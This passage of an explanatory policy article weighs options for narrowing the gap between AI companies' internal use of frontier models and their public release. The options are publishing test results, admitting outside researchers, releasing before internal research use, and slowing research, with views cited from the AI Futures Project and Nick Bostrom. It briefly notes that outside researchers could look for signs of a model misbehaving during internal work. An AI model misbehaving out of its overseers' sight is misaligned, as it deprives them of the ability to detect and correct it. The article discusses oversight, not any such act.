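| Nothing | 122 days | 122 days | About 5 points |
| Publishes test results on March 1 | 122 days | None | About 5 points |
| Admits outside researchers on March 1, who publish on March 31 | 122 days | 30 days | About 5 points |
| Gives defenders the model on March 1 and announces why | 122 days | None | About 5 points |
| Releases the model on May 1, and only then lets staff use it | None | None | Close to zero at first |
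| Does its research at half speed, on the original dates | 122 days | 122 days | About 2.5 points |

Publishing test results is the easiest change. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview, though six weeks later than Maheshwari and colleagues would want. Published results could help people prepare for a model's abilities and would give attackers little they could use. But outsiders would have to trust the results, and the announcement might attract people who want to steal the model.

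Outside researchers could check some of those claims. They could also look for signs that a model was misbehaving during internal work, which a published score wouldn't show. The knowledge gap shrinks only if the company lets them publish. Their access does little to spread power, because the company can withdraw it. A few dozen researchers also can't try a model in as many ways as millions of customers can.

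In a footnote, the AI Futures author goes further than the main recommendation, saying that companies should release any model that can do nearly all of their AI research before using it for that research. This would stop a company from using an unreleased model to extend a secret research lead. It would also give attackers and rivals the model sooner, and the company in the example above would lose two months of research. The author accepts that internal use may help a company judge whether a model is safe, but would rather the company learn this from lower-stakes work first. A filter on AI research like the one in Fable 5 would limit what rivals gained, but the company would keep its advantage if its own staff could use the model without the filter.

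Slowing research is the only change in the table that narrows the capability gap without giving attackers anything. OpenAI did something like this for a few weeks with Astra. A longer slowdown is harder because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. In July, the AI Futures Project proposed slowing research enough to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

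The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) would put the pause later. He considers the interests of people alive now and compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. By the AI Futures author's reasoning, that pause would be much less useful if the company kept using the AGI to build its successor. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.
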